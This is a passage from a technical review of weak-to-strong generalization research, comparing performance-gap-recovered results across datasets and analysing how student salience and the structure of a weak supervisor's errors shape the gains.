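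When each question has only two possible answers, the check needs trusted labels only where the student and supervisor disagree, because they score the same everywhere else. A few dozen such labels would usually be enough to show which is better when the split is as lopsided as 12 to 4. But if the student corrects nine mistakes for every eight it introduces, more than a thousand would be needed. The harder problem is getting any trusted labels for tasks that people can't evaluate.

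### Multiple-choice questions with newer models

Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students on five multiple-choice datasets in their original format, again with random weak labels. The weak supervisors were small pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned on the task. The table shows scores for the largest student in each model family, including its score before any training.

| Dataset | Supervisor → student | Supervisor's score | Student before training | Student after training | Ceiling | PGR |
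|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 46.2% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% | 98% |
| ARC-Easy | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 63.3% | 92.6% | 96.7% | 97.6% | 97% |
| OpenBookQA | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 38.6% | 73.2% | 79.0% | 80.0% | 98% |
| SciQ | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 71.3% | 93.0% | 94.7% | 96.1% | 94% |
| SocialIQA | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 43.6% | 55.8% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 96% |
| ARC-Challenge | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 33.4% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 73.0% | 99% |
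| ARC-Easy | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 50.1% | 84.5% | 88.9% | 92.0% | 93% |
| OpenBookQA | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 33.4% | 65.4% | 54.2% | 80.0% | 45% |
| SciQ | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 60.3% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 100% |
| SocialIQA | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 38.5% | 62.2% | 67.0% | 70.3% | 90% |

These PGRs are far higher than OpenAI's, mostly because of the students' starting ability. Before training on weak labels, Qwen3-14B had already covered about 85% of the distance from supervisor to ceiling on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, it had covered 41%, and training on weak labels added 16 points.

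The clearest failure was OLMo2 on OpenBookQA, where training on weak labels lowered the student's score by 11 points. PGR was still 45% because the student remained well above its very weak supervisor. With Qwen3 models, PGR on the same dataset was 98%, so PGR on one dataset can vary widely even in a fixed format. PGR on SciQ also varied, from about 45% in the two-way experiments above to 94% or more here.

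### Mathematics and code

Results on mathematical problems range from a small loss to nearly complete recovery. Smaller gains might have been expected, since *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) points out that guessing helps very little when a problem requires a worked-out answer, unlike in classification. GSM8K consists of school word problems, MATH consists of competition problems, and AIME is a harder competition for high-school students.

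| Test | Supervisor → student | Supervisor's score | Student's score | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B → 70B | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.4% | 7% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek pair | 48.4% | 62.4% | 75.7% | 51% |
| MATH | DeepSeek pair | 11.4% | 16.8% | 19.6% | 66% |
| MATH | Gemma 3 1B → Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 43.0% | 51.7% | −7% |
| AIME | Qwen3 1.7B → 4B | 4.3% | 19.6% | 22.9% | 82% |
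| AIME | Qwen3 1.7B → 8B | 4.3% | 26.0% | 27.4% | 94% |
| AIME | Qwen3 4B → 8B | 10.9% | 27.2% | 28.7% | 92% |

The first three rows come from *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) and describe students without the paper's improvements. The paper gives each student's score and PGR with and without those improvements, which provides two equations that determine the supervisor's score and the ceiling. For Llama 3 on MATH, the paper reports a PGR of 36%.

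The other rows come from Uzunoğlu and colleagues, who trained by reinforcement learning. The student receives a reward if its final answer to a problem matches the weak label. Their Qwen3 results look excellent, but Qwen models are known to improve under this kind of training even when the rewards carry no useful information. The team therefore repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, which is less prone to this. Naive training lowered that model's score from 45.8% to 43.0%, just below its supervisor's. The difference between 94% and −7% may therefore have more to do with the model family than with mathematics, though the test and the amount of data changed too.

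In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo gained no mathematical reasoning ability from weak models. The paper also proves, within a simplified statistical model, that training on weak labels does not converge to the right function however much data there is, because the labels are biased as well as noisy.

The best evidence for code is still the PGR of 0.47 from the method that Anthropic's AI agents developed on chat data. According to Anthropic, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), that was double the human baseline.

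### Preference data

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* comes closest to repeating OpenAI's reward-modelling experiments on public data. It uses six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Llama 1B supervises Llama 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B supervises Qwen3 8B. Each score is a mean over three runs.

| Dataset | Weakly labelled examples | Llama: supervisor / student / ceiling | PGR | Qwen3: supervisor / student / ceiling | PGR |
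|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 57,698 | 69.5 / 72.6 / 72.6 | 99% | 71.1 / 71.5 / 71.3 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | 26,874 | 74.9 / 76.7 / 77.3 | 73% | 77.0 / 76.6 / 77.4 | −89% |
| HelpSteer3 | 8,854 | 74.0 / 75.7 / 79.3 | 32% | 75.7 / 72.7 / 79.2 | −88% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 21,127 | 70.0 / 73.1 / 72.5 | 123% | 71.8 / 73.3 / 72.7 | 161% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 13,437 | 85.9 / 90.8 / 89.3 | 146% | 88.0 / 88.8 / 88.1 | about 1,000% |
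| RAIL | 3,931 | 89.2 / 90.2 / 91.1 | 56% | 89.3 / 88.8 / 92.0 | −19% |

Most of the PGRs in the last column are meaningless because the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was so small. In four of the six Qwen3 comparisons it was below one point, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it was 0.08 points, about one question in a test set of 1,222.

Dividing the total gain by the total gap over all six datasets gives a more stable figure, about 84% for the Llama models and −16% for the Qwen3 models. Neither is close to OpenAI's 10%. The Llama models had already had instruction training, which normally includes learning from human preferences, whereas OpenAI started from models that had only been pretrained. This might explain why the Llama models learned more from weak preference labels, but it does not explain the Qwen3 result.

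The gain also depends on which dataset the student is tested on. The paper tested every model on the other two datasets in its category. In 17 of these 24 transfers, the naive student's lead over its supervisor was larger on the new dataset than on its training dataset. A larger lead doesn't mean the student transferred well. A Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% there but 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, where its supervisor scored 53.0%.

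### Chess and vision

The chess prompts used by Uzunoğlu and colleagues list the pieces and their squares, while OpenAI's gave the moves of the game. Pretraining on game records would help less with a list of pieces and squares, which fits with the students' scores of zero before training.

Their chess results also show that the ceiling depends on which examples the models train on. When Qwen3-14B trained on correct labels for randomly chosen puzzles, it solved 39.9% of the test puzzles. With correct labels for an equal number of puzzles that a separate network had selected as reliably labelled, it solved 43.6%. With the weak labels for those selected puzzles, it solved 44.1%, above the usual ceiling. The same selection method raised OLMo2-13B's score only from 38.3% to 41.5%, well short of its ceiling of 54.5%.

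Later vision experiments go beyond OpenAI's ImageNet experiment to other kinds of images and models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* keeps AlexNet as supervisor and a DINO model as student, but adds datasets of wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) uses CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, as the student. Ordinary image classifiers supervise it on DomainNet, which shows objects in styles from photographs to sketches. Only small parts of CLIP adapt to the weak labels, through a linear probe or a learned prompt, so the training is much more limited than the fine-tuning in the language experiments.

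Nobody appears to have repeated OpenAI's full comparison, which ran language tasks, chess and reward modelling on one series of models of many sizes. Later studies each cover one or two task families, or several under different protocols. Most use open models far behind the strongest current ones.

### Can simple features of a task predict the gain?

Supervisor accuracy is a poor predictor of PGR. GPT-2 was about 65% accurate on both SciQ and BoolQ, but PGR was 46% on one and 4% on the other. The OLMo2 supervisor scored 33.4% on both ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA. Its 13B student recovered 99% of the gap on ARC-Challenge but ended up worse than it started on OpenBookQA.

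The six preference datasets allow a slightly more systematic test. The table gives the rank correlation between each feature and the student's gain in points. A value of 1 means the datasets rank in the same order on the feature and the gain, and −1 means the order is reversed.

| Feature | Llama pair | Qwen3 pair |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | −0.37 | −0.31 |
| Size of the gap | 0.43 | −0.66 |
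| Number of weakly labelled examples | 0.60 | 0.49 |

With only six datasets, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and these are all much weaker.

The correlation between the gain and the size of the gap has opposite signs for the two pairs. Even the positive correlation is suspect, because both the gain and the gap are calculated from the supervisor's score. If the supervisor scores low on a test set by chance, both go up. Like PGR, the gap cannot be known in advance.

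Dataset size has the most consistent correlation with gains, which are larger on larger datasets. The OLMo2 results, however, show the opposite. OpenBookQA has about 5,000 training questions and ARC-Challenge about 1,100, so the student that got worse, on OpenBookQA, had probably seen several times as many wrong labels. Larger preference datasets also differ from smaller ones in who wrote the answers and who judged them, and six datasets are too few to separate these factors.

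Naive PGR ranged from 4% to 46% in the two-way language questions above, from 45% to 100% in multiple choice, and from −7% to 94% in mathematics. Multiple choice had the highest range, but its students also started closest to their ceilings. The ranges overlap too much for answer format to be much help in predicting PGR on a new task.

Some property of the data still seems to affect the gain, and none of the four simple features seems to capture it. The same three preference datasets (Anthropic Helpful, Anthropic Harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF) gave the largest gains in points for both pairs of models, which would happen by chance one time in 20, and SciQ, CosmosQA and BoolQ ranked in the same order under two supervisors. But the evidence comes from three language datasets with one student and six preference datasets with two. Even the correlation between gains and similarity of mistakes in *Great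 Models Think Alike* rests on only 15 datasets.

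## Whether the strong student already represents the task

Supervisor accuracy, dataset size and answer format don't measure what the student learned before the experiment. Burns and colleagues suggest that weak-to-strong training works when the task is *salient* to the student, meaning that the student's pretrained representations already express the task readily. They don't define salience exactly, and they list finding a good definition as an open problem.

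Salience is different from capability, which is what the model can learn from correct labels. The strong ceiling measures capability. With enough correct labels, a large language model could probably learn to tell whether a text contains an odd number of commas, but pretraining is unlikely to have given it a feature for that. A student can pick out an existing feature from weak labels even if many of them are wrong, but a student that has to build a new feature from them will tend to learn the errors too. So a task could have a high ceiling and still yield a small gain.

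### Prompting the untrained student

The most direct check is to prompt the student before fine-tuning it. A zero-shot prompt describes the task, and a few-shot prompt also includes a few labelled examples. Burns and colleagues tried both on seven language tasks. Most model sizes did poorly, even with five correctly labelled examples. The largest model did far better, and on many tasks prompting it with five examples worked about as well as fine-tuning it on correct labels.

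PGR on language tasks also rose with student size, which fits the salience explanation, but many things improve with model size. The paper averages the prompting results over the seven tasks, so we can't tell whether the tasks where prompting worked best also had the largest gains.

The team also tried prompting with five examples labelled by the weak supervisor. These worked worse than five correct examples, but for the largest students they matched or beat naive fine-tuning on weak labels. Five labels can teach a model little, so this is decent evidence that weak labels mainly indicate which task to do. The team warns that similar questions probably appeared in the pretraining data, which may help prompting more than fine-tuning.

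Prompting can also badly underestimate salience. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) found that pretrained Llama 3 models often did no better than guessing on three benchmarks, even with a highly optimised prompt. The tasks were judging whether answers are true, checking mathematical solutions, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers. The same models did much better with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm that uses no correct labels.

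ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or revises labels one at a time. It looks for a set of labels $D$ with a high score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labels}) - I(D)$$

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, so it favors labels that all follow one concept the model has. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms. ICM keeps any change that raises the score, and sometimes one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. On the truthfulness and mathematical solution tasks, the resulting labels worked as well as correct ones. The models evidently had usable concepts for both tasks that the prompt had not brought out.

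To find where this fails, the team generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing. A 70-billion-parameter model can surely recognise the word "sun", but nothing in the question "which poem is better?" indicates that mentioning the sun matters.

The poems suggest that "salient" has two meanings. A feature can be easy to find in the model's representations, or it can be the one the model uses when given only a description of the task. Prompting and ICM test the second kind of salience. In weak-to-strong training, the labels help to pick out the feature, so how easy it is to find probably matters more. A supervisor that had learned the sun rule could easily teach it to the strong student.

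### Competing features

Salience is also relative, because a dataset can contain several features that a model could use to sort the examples. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on political statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning. The prompt asked for one or the other. Most methods did well when asked for political leaning and badly when asked for correctness, because they found political leaning either way. Toxicity had the same effect in a set of news-site comments.

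Weak labels would rule out some of these competing features. Suppose political leaning is unrelated to truth and to the supervisor's mistakes, and the supervisor is 70% accurate on balanced two-way questions. A student that answers by political leaning will match about 50% of the weak labels, and one that answers correctly will match 70%, so training favours answering correctly. But weak labels can't rule out the features the supervisor itself relies on.

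Burns and colleagues expect imitation of the supervisor's errors to become a bigger problem for superhuman models. A model trained on human text will probably have salient representations of what people would say, including their mistakes, whereas today's students gained little in training from learning how small language models go wrong. A salient representation of the task may not help much if the supervisor's judgement is just as salient.

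### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a task is easy to read off the student's activations. Burns and colleagues fitted probes to the final activations of a strong model and compared them with fine-tuning, averaged over a subset of the language tasks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the pretrained model, correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe with correct labels | 78% |
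| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

The ten-point gap between the first and last rows roughly measures what the model could learn but did not yet express in a simple form. The measure is rough because a probe on the final layer misses features present in earlier layers or encoded nonlinearly.

The middle row is surprising because training on partly wrong labels made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, closing 60% of the gap. The probe also noticeably outperformed the naive student, so the student's representations contained information that its answers did not use. Salience is therefore partly a result of weak-to-strong training. Measuring it in the pretrained model gives only the starting point, and the amount that training adds may well differ between tasks.

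Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared probe accuracy with weak-to-strong results. They used snapshots saved during the pretraining of two open language models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. A model with about a billion parameters supervised each snapshot on two preference datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The earliest snapshots, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, failed to beat their supervisor. Later ones did, and their accuracy eventually levelled off.

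The table shows how much of the variation in student accuracy each predictor accounts for over the first 50 snapshots (R², where 1 is a perfect linear fit). The alternative predictor is evaluation loss, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

| Student and dataset | Probe accuracy | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
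| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Each student family has a single supervisor per dataset, so the gain in points is the student's accuracy minus a constant, and the R² values for accuracy also apply to the gain. They do not apply to PGR, because the ceiling changes from snapshot to snapshot.

The correlation between probe accuracy and student accuracy is less impressive than it looks. According to the paper's description, the students were linear heads on a frozen model. A probe is the same kind of classifier trained on correct labels, so its accuracy is close to what the student would reach if it were trained on correct labels too. Probe accuracy and student accuracy also both climb steeply early in pretraining, and any two quantities that do so will correlate. Finally, the study varies the student within two preference datasets. This shows that a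 student gains more as its representation of a task improves, but not whether probes would correctly rank chess, film reviews and reward modelling by weak-to-strong gain.

The paper also has a mathematical model that separates salience from capability. It treats the task as a direction in a high-dimensional space, and pretraining sets the student's starting direction. A student that starts in a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. If a student starts close enough to the true direction, training on weak labels pulls it closer, until the supervisor's systematic errors stop further progress. In a simulation where students differed only in their starting direction, those with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the true direction never beat the supervisor, while those starting at 0.7 or more quickly did.

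### Training on task text

Burns and colleagues also tried to raise salience directly. Earlier work had shown that a language model trained on online reviews, without any labels, develops a clear internal representation of sentiment. The team applied the same idea to reward modelling through generative fine-tuning. Before the weak-to-strong step, they trained the student to generate the conversations in the ChatGPT comparison data, using every answer and ignoring which one people preferred.

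Generative fine-tuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The ceiling model had the same extra training, so the gain doesn't come from comparison with a ceiling trained without it. PGR also improved when the supervisor had the extra training. Stopping training at the point of best accuracy on correct labels raised PGR further, to about 30–40%, which is comparable to the language and chess results. Without correct labels to decide when to stop, only the gain of 10 to 20 points is available.

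This is the best evidence that salience matters, because the team changed the student and the gain changed, with the task and the weak labels held fixed. There are still a few gaps in the argument:

- The text may have leaked some information. It included bad answers as well as good ones, so it did not reveal the preferences directly. But some of the answers came from humans or stronger models, and a student that learns to write like them may pick up what a good answer looks like.
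- The team did not report probe accuracy on preferences before and after, so we don't know that salience is what changed.
- They did not try the method on language tasks or chess. If low salience is why reward modelling did badly, task text should help less on tasks that are already salient.

### The theory of feature elicitation

Many theoretical papers on weak-to-strong training assume that the student's representations stay fixed, so they cannot describe a feature becoming more salient. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a two-layer network whose features do change. An input $x$, standing for a prompt and an answer, is a vector with $d$ dimensions. The true reward is a sum over $K$ tasks:

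$$r^*(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k^*(\theta_k^\top x)$$

Each task depends on the input only through one hidden direction $\theta_k$. Training targets a single task, $\kappa$, and there are three main assumptions:

1. Pretraining has narrowed the student's search. For each task, the student has a group of neurons and a subspace $V_k$ with only $s$ dimensions, far fewer than $d$, that contains $\theta_k$. It does not have $\theta_k$ itself.
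2. The weak supervisor is a small network specialised on task $\kappa$. Its neurons point almost exactly along $\theta_\kappa$, and its output is close to the true reward for that task.
3. The student generates its own training inputs, and nearly all of them lie in $V_\kappa$. The share that does is $\lambda_\kappa$.

The student trains on a transformed version of the supervisor's scores. The main theorem is that, after about $s^{3/2}$ steps (ignoring logarithmic factors), a constant fraction of the student's neurons for the task satisfy

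$$\theta_\kappa^\top \hat{w} \ge 1 - \tilde{\varepsilon}$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the direction of a trained neuron and $\tilde{\varepsilon}$ is a small error. So these neurons have found the hidden direction, and the time they need depends on the size of the subspace rather than the size of the whole space. A neuron that starts at random inside $V_\kappa$ already has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{s}$ with $\theta_\kappa$. At first each training step increases the overlap in proportion to its current size, so it grows exponentially.

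In a simulation with $d = 1024$ and $s = 128$, weak-to-strong training brought suitable neurons to an overlap of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on the true task reward, with inputs from the whole space, had not finished after 20 million steps. It also damaged the neurons for a related task, while weak-to-strong training left those neurons intact.

The theorem also implies that, up to logarithmic factors, the error $\tilde{\varepsilon}$ cannot go below the largest of three numbers: the supervisor's error in direction, its error in output, and $1 - \lambda_\kappa$, the share of the student's inputs that are off-task. Awano and Suzuki use this limit to explain why generative fine-tuning helps. Training on task text concentrates what the student generates on the task, which reduces $1 - \lambda_\kappa$. If the supervisor's two errors are 0.02 and the off-task share is 0.08,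 halving that share roughly halves the limit. If one of the supervisor's errors is 0.1, halving the share leaves the limit unchanged. The theory therefore predicts that task text helps only while the off-task share is larger than both of the supervisor's errors. It also predicts a drawback, since the extra training may pull neurons for other tasks towards this one.

The link to OpenAI's result is looser than it looks, partly because OpenAI's students trained on a fixed set of comparisons and did not generate their own inputs. More importantly, the theorem does not show that the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor on the target task, because the supervisor's errors limit the result. Awano and Suzuki say the student surpasses the supervisor in the sense that it learns the task and keeps its other abilities, but PGR doesn't measure that. The proof also covers only the first layer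 and requires the target function to be symmetric around zero, and the experiments use synthetic data.

Still, the theory suggests a more precise definition of salience. A task is more salient when pretraining has narrowed it to a smaller subspace, so $s$ could serve as a measure. But the theory takes the subspace as given, so using this measure would require a way to estimate $s$ in a real language model.

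### Predicting which questions the student can answer

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, without needing correct labels for the task at hand. The researchers recorded which questions Qwen-14B answered correctly in ARC, a set of school science questions with known answers, then fine-tuned the model to predict this from the question alone. The output is called P(IK), for the probability that "I know" the answer.

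On a new dataset, the student trains on its own answers to questions where P(IK) is above 0.8. For the other questions, it trains on weak labels, each adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, this method raised PGR from 45% to 71% on SciQ, from 18% to 41% on BoolQ and from 21% to 45% on CosmosQA.

Choosing between the two kinds of label accounts for only part of this. When the student learned to predict P(IK) on ARC but trained on the weak labels without selection, PGR was already 64% on SciQ, 33% on BoolQ and 30% on CosmosQA. Practice at judging its own answers may have made correctness more salient to the student, or the student may have benefited from the correct labels in ARC, which ordinary weak-to-strong students don't get.

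The team also tested how well the predictor carries over to other datasets. The table shows AUROC, which here is the probability that a question the model can answer gets a higher P(IK) than one it cannot, so guessing gives 50%.

| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 92% | 89% |
| CosmosQA (commonsense) | 88% | 80% |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 85% | 79% |
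| Winogrande (resolving ambiguous references) | 73% | 64% |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 69% | 48% |

The predictor worked well on another science dataset, reasonably well on the next two and not at all on mathematics. Winogrande and GSM8K were also much harder for Qwen-14B than most of the other datasets. So the predictor was worst on tasks that were hard and unlike the training questions, which are the tasks people would most want a forecast for.

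SciQ, CosmosQA and BoolQ are in the same order here as for naive PGR, but this would happen by chance one time in six. AUROC measures how well the model separates questions it can answer from those it can't, not how many it can answer. The average P(IK) over a dataset would be more relevant, but the paper doesn't test whether this average predicts the gain, and a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that averages are comparable between datasets.

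### Avoiding a circular explanation

Salience can explain why a model gains more on one task than another only if it is measured independently of the gain. For example, if the only evidence that school science is more salient to Qwen-14B is that the model gained more on SciQ than on BoolQ, then attributing the difference to salience just restates the result. Forecasting the gain also requires a measure of salience that is available before training.

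| Measure | Available before weak-to-strong training? | Needs correct labels for the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting accuracy | Yes | Yes, to score the answers |
| Probe on the pretrained model | Yes | Yes |
| Probe after fine-tuning on weak labels | No | Yes |
| Change in PGR from training on task text | No | Yes |
| P(IK) trained on another dataset | Yes | No |

Prompting accuracy and probes on the pretrained model both avoid the circularity, because they could be high on a task with a small gain, which would count against the explanation. However, anyone with enough correct labels to score a probe could use the same labels to score the trained student, so these measures save computing time but still require trusted answers. P(IK) also avoids the circularity and needs no labels for the new task, but its failure on GSM8K makes it hard to trust on unfamiliar tasks.

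The obvious test is to measure probe accuracy on each of OpenAI's 22 language datasets and see whether it predicts PGR. Burns and colleagues ran probes on many of these tasks but did not report this comparison.

Chess gives a rough test of whether prompting accuracy predicts PGR, and the results suggest that it doesn't. OpenAI's larger models solved more puzzles without being trained on them, so by this measure chess was more salient to them, yet their PGR was lower for any given supervisor. Pretraining on game records, which is much like generative fine-tuning, did not prevent this decline.

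A defender of salience could reply that the chess games made predicting a decent player's move salient, rather than finding the best move. This is plausible, but the argument would be circular again without a separate measurement, such as a probe for the best move.

The other possibility is that when salience is high, weak labels can add little and do a lot of damage. A student that already beats its supervisor needs at most a hint about the task and the answer format, and further training on wrong moves can lower its score, as it did for some of the chess students. However, Qwen3-14B started far above its supervisor on all five multiple-choice datasets and still improved. Whether a student keeps its initial accuracy probably depends on how easily it can learn the supervisor's mistakes, which no measure of the task's salience captures.

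## The structure of the supervisor's errors

Equally accurate supervisors can produce very different gains, as the GPT-2 supervisors on SciQ and BoolQ did. Accuracy measures how many errors a supervisor makes, but not which examples they fall on or whether a student could learn to reproduce them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the result of naive training depends heavily on both.

### Why random errors average out

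Suppose a training set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 50 of each of 20 kinds, and all questions of one kind have the same correct answer. A very simple student learns one answer per kind by taking the majority label for that kind. Two supervisors each label about 200 questions wrongly, so both are about 80% accurate.

The first supervisor makes its mistakes at random, so each kind of question has about 10 wrong labels out of 50. For any one kind, the chance that 25 or more are wrong is about two in a million. The student learns the right answer for every kind and scores 100% on new questions.

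The second supervisor is wrong on every long prompt and right on everything else. If the long prompts make up four of the 20 kinds, all 50 labels for each of those four kinds are wrong. The student learns four wrong answers and scores 80%, the same as its supervisor. Ten times as much data would not help, because all 500 labels for each of those kinds would then be wrong.

Now suppose the long prompts are spread evenly across the 20 kinds, and the student cannot tell long prompts from short ones. Each kind again has 10 wrong labels out of 50, and the student scores 100%. The supervisor's errors are as systematic as before, but this student cannot learn to reproduce them, so the same errors can be systematic for one student and act as noise for another.

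Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) generalise this idea in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They argue that a student corrects its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors. In the example, a student that doesn't recognise long prompts would have to get 40 correctly labelled questions wrong to fit 10 wrong labels, whereas a student that recognises them can fit the wrong labels without making other errors.

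The formula for flipped test labels, $a' = e + (1-2e)\,a$, also applies to random errors in training labels. A classifier with true accuracy $a$ matches a share $a'$ of the weak labels, and $a'$ rises with $a$ as long as $e$ is below one half, so the most accurate classifier still fits the labels best. *SIMIT* (2026), a method by which vision-language models improve themselves at test time, includes an analysis of how much wrong labels overlap with the model's own failures, because errors unrelated to the input do little harm, while errors concentrated on those failures reinforce them.

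Random errors still increase the number of examples a student needs, because they shrink the difference between a good classifier and a bad one by the factor $1-2e$, where $e$ is the fraction of wrong labels. Telling the two apart takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many examples, which is 2.8 times as many when 20% of the labels are wrong and 2,500 times as many when 49% are.

### Errors that the student can represent

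For tasks with numerical answers, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact. Their student is a linear model on fixed features with unlimited weakly labelled data. Its features split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, $e_\parallel$, and a part that it cannot, $e_\perp$. The average squared errors are then

$$\text{supervisor: } \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student: } A + \|e_\parallel\|^2$$

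Here $A$ is the error that the student would make even with correct labels. The student reproduces all of the first part of the supervisor's error and none of the second, so it outperforms the supervisor whenever $\|e_\perp\|^2$ is larger than $A$.

In one of their examples, the supervisor's error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The numbers fit a floor of $A = 2$ on the student's error and a supervisor error made up of two parts, 4 and 1. If the student drops the 4 and keeps the 1, its error is $2 + 1 = 3$. If it keeps the 4 and drops the 1, its error is $2 + 4 = 6$, which is higher than its supervisor's.

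Labels with systematic errors can mislead people as well as models. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates a researcher who uses AI labels on medical notes to estimate the effect of a treatment. One labeller flips 15% of its labels at random. Another is highly accurate overall but misses 30% of the true positives among untreated patients and only 3% among treated ones. The second labeller's errors can substantially bias the estimated effect.

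### Experiments with artificial errors

Burns and colleagues tested how much this matters in three experiments. The first used linear probes on SciQ, which let the team control what the student could imitate. They took activations from a medium-sized GPT-4-family model and trained supervisors on only the first few features, with 10,000 correctly labelled examples. The students learned from 13,000 weak labels and had access to more features, including all those of their supervisor, so a student could copy its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features.

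- With these easily copied supervisors, the students improved very little. They agreed with their supervisor on far more test questions than the supervisor got right, so they had learned many of its mistakes.
- With random flips instead, at the same label accuracy, the students did much better than their labels.
- The team then combined the two, by adding various amounts of random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. A student with all the features ended up close to the accuracy of that supervisor before the flips.

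The third result is the most informative, because the student removed the errors introduced by the added flips but kept the supervisor's own. For example, if the supervisor is 75% accurate and the added flips lower the accuracy of its labels to 65%, the student recovers to only about 75%.

This may also explain why adding random noise to the labels of real supervisors did not make students more accurate when Burns and colleagues tried it. The noise made students reproduce the weak labels less well, especially early in training, but it obscured the correct labels as much as the supervisor's systematic errors. A loss function designed for noisy labels did not help either.

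In the second experiment, the team kept the accuracy of a real weak supervisor but changed which labels were wrong. They compared that supervisor's own labels with five artificial sets, each made by flipping the same number of correct labels. The errors fell on:

- the examples that the weak supervisor really got wrong
- random examples
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the strong ceiling was least confident
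- the examples that the strong ceiling got right most confidently

PGR varied widely between these sets, even though all six had the same accuracy. With a real supervisor, the students often generalized at first and then started to learn its errors. They learned the errors much faster when the wrong labels were on the longest prompts, presumably because any language model can easily tell a long prompt from a short one. With random flips, the students often kept improving throughout training.

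These artificial errors are more extreme than anything a real supervisor is likely to produce. The last set is close to sabotage, because the labels are wrong exactly where the student could be surest of the right answer. Random flips are unrealistically favorable to the student, and Burns and colleagues point out that it is trivial to choose errors that lead to good generalization. The experiment shows that error structure can change the gain a lot, but not that real supervisors differ enough to have this effect.

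The third experiment made the supervisor's labels trivial to copy by ending every prompt with a sentence that gave the label, such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the added confidence term, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed real gains.

This is a cleaner comparison than the second experiment, because the supervisor's errors stayed the same and only the ease of copying them changed. It also suggests that a student able to predict its supervisor's answers almost perfectly wouldn't need the label in the prompt to copy the errors.

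### Larger students copy fewer errors

Real students can't predict their supervisors that well. Burns and colleagues measured this by *agreement*, the share of test examples on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Suppose the supervisor is again right on 70 of 100 questions, and the student agrees with it on 84 and is right on 12 of the 16 disagreements. The student then agrees with 66 of the supervisor's 70 correct answers (94%) and with 18 of its 30 mistakes (60%). The 60% measures how much the student copies the supervisor's errors.

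Naively trained students agreed with their supervisors at a high rate in every family of tasks, often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. But larger students agreed less than smaller ones on language tasks, reward modelling and chess. On language tasks, the decline was especially strong for examples that the supervisor got wrong.

Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors, which is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit any set of labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. This explanation fits the language results, where PGR rose with student size, but it fits reward modelling badly, because agreement also fell there while PGR stayed around 10%.

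Lower agreement with the supervisor helps only if most of the labels the student rejects are wrong. If a supervisor is 62% accurate on two-way questions and the student departs from 10% of its correct answers and 10% of its mistakes, the student loses 6.2 points and regains 3.8. With supervisor accuracy $a$, the student must reject wrong labels at more than $a/(1-a)$ times the rate at which it rejects correct ones to improve on the supervisor. That ratio is 1.6 for a supervisor at 62% and 4 for one at 80%. Indiscriminate disagreement therefore does less harm with a weak supervisor than with a good one, but it still lowers accuracy.

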